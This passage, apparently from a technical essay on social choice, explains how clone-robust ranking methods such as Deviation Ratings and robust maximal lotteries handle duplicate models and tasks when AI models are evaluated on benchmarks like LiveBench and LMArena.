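The skating results are weak evidence about the rules, because these competitions usually had a clear winner. The juries are the closest to reward learning, since a language model wrote the options. With five jurors, a near-clone pair is one that exactly one juror separated, and ranked pairs failed on 17% of these pairs. Ranked pairs passed for every perfect clone, and Borda passed for 91% of them. The clone-independent rules do better than Borda on near-clones, but their guarantee holds only for perfect clones.

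### Ranking AI models

Leaderboards also have to deal with duplicates, because a company can enter many versions of one model and many tasks can test the same skill. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that ignores exact copies of models or tasks.

They describe evaluation as a game with three players. Two players each pick a model, and the third picks a task. Each model player receives its model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The task player receives the absolute difference between the two scores, and so prefers tasks that separate the models.

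Suppose a mediator draws all three choices from a joint distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice. A choice's deviation rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is at most zero in equilibrium. Many equilibria may exist, so the method makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings that reach this limit, and repeats this for the others.

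An exact copy of a model has the same gain as the original under any distribution. The copy adds joint choices, but their payoffs match those with the original, so no new combination of gains becomes possible. The procedure therefore returns the same ratings as before. The same argument applies to copied tasks.

With only two players and zero-sum payoffs, the deviation rating is the average margin against an equilibrium strategy, up to a constant. It would rate a, b and c equally, and similar ties occur on real benchmarks. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Each was particularly good at a different task. A developer choosing one model for every purpose would learn little from this tie, but the ranking does not depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes.

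A second test used scores on Atari games. Human players ranked 18th out of 20 by simple average but seventh by deviation rating. Marris and colleagues suggest that the average included many games that reward fast reflexes, while humans did relatively well on games that the AI agents found hard.

Khalaf and colleagues rank models with lotteries but warn that a maximal lottery can change abruptly with the mix of voters. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to the other two models, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, and every margin is 0.6. If English speakers are 51% of the voters, the maximal lottery gives model 1 100% probability. If they are 49%, model 1 gets about 50%, and model 3 gets nearly all the rest.

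The robust lottery instead maximises the worst average margin over a range of possible voter mixes. If the range includes every mix of the two groups, the lottery gives model 1 two thirds and model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of comparisons against any rival in either group, while model 1 alone wins 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The result about copies that are no better than the original also holds here, provided its condition is met for every mix in the range. The result doesn't cover a new version that is slightly better in one language.

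Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 votes about 23 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery for all mixes also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and its lowest win rate in any language group was higher than the ordinary lottery's. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to compute it, while the robust lottery's was about 2 points lower.

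The win rates behind these lotteries are imprecise. The 2,565 votes on Chinese prompts are spread over 253 pairs of models, or about ten per pair, so a typical win rate in that group has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The 23 models include several near-copies, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning. One could test robustness to near-copies by removing one model from each such pair and checking how much the other models' probabilities change.
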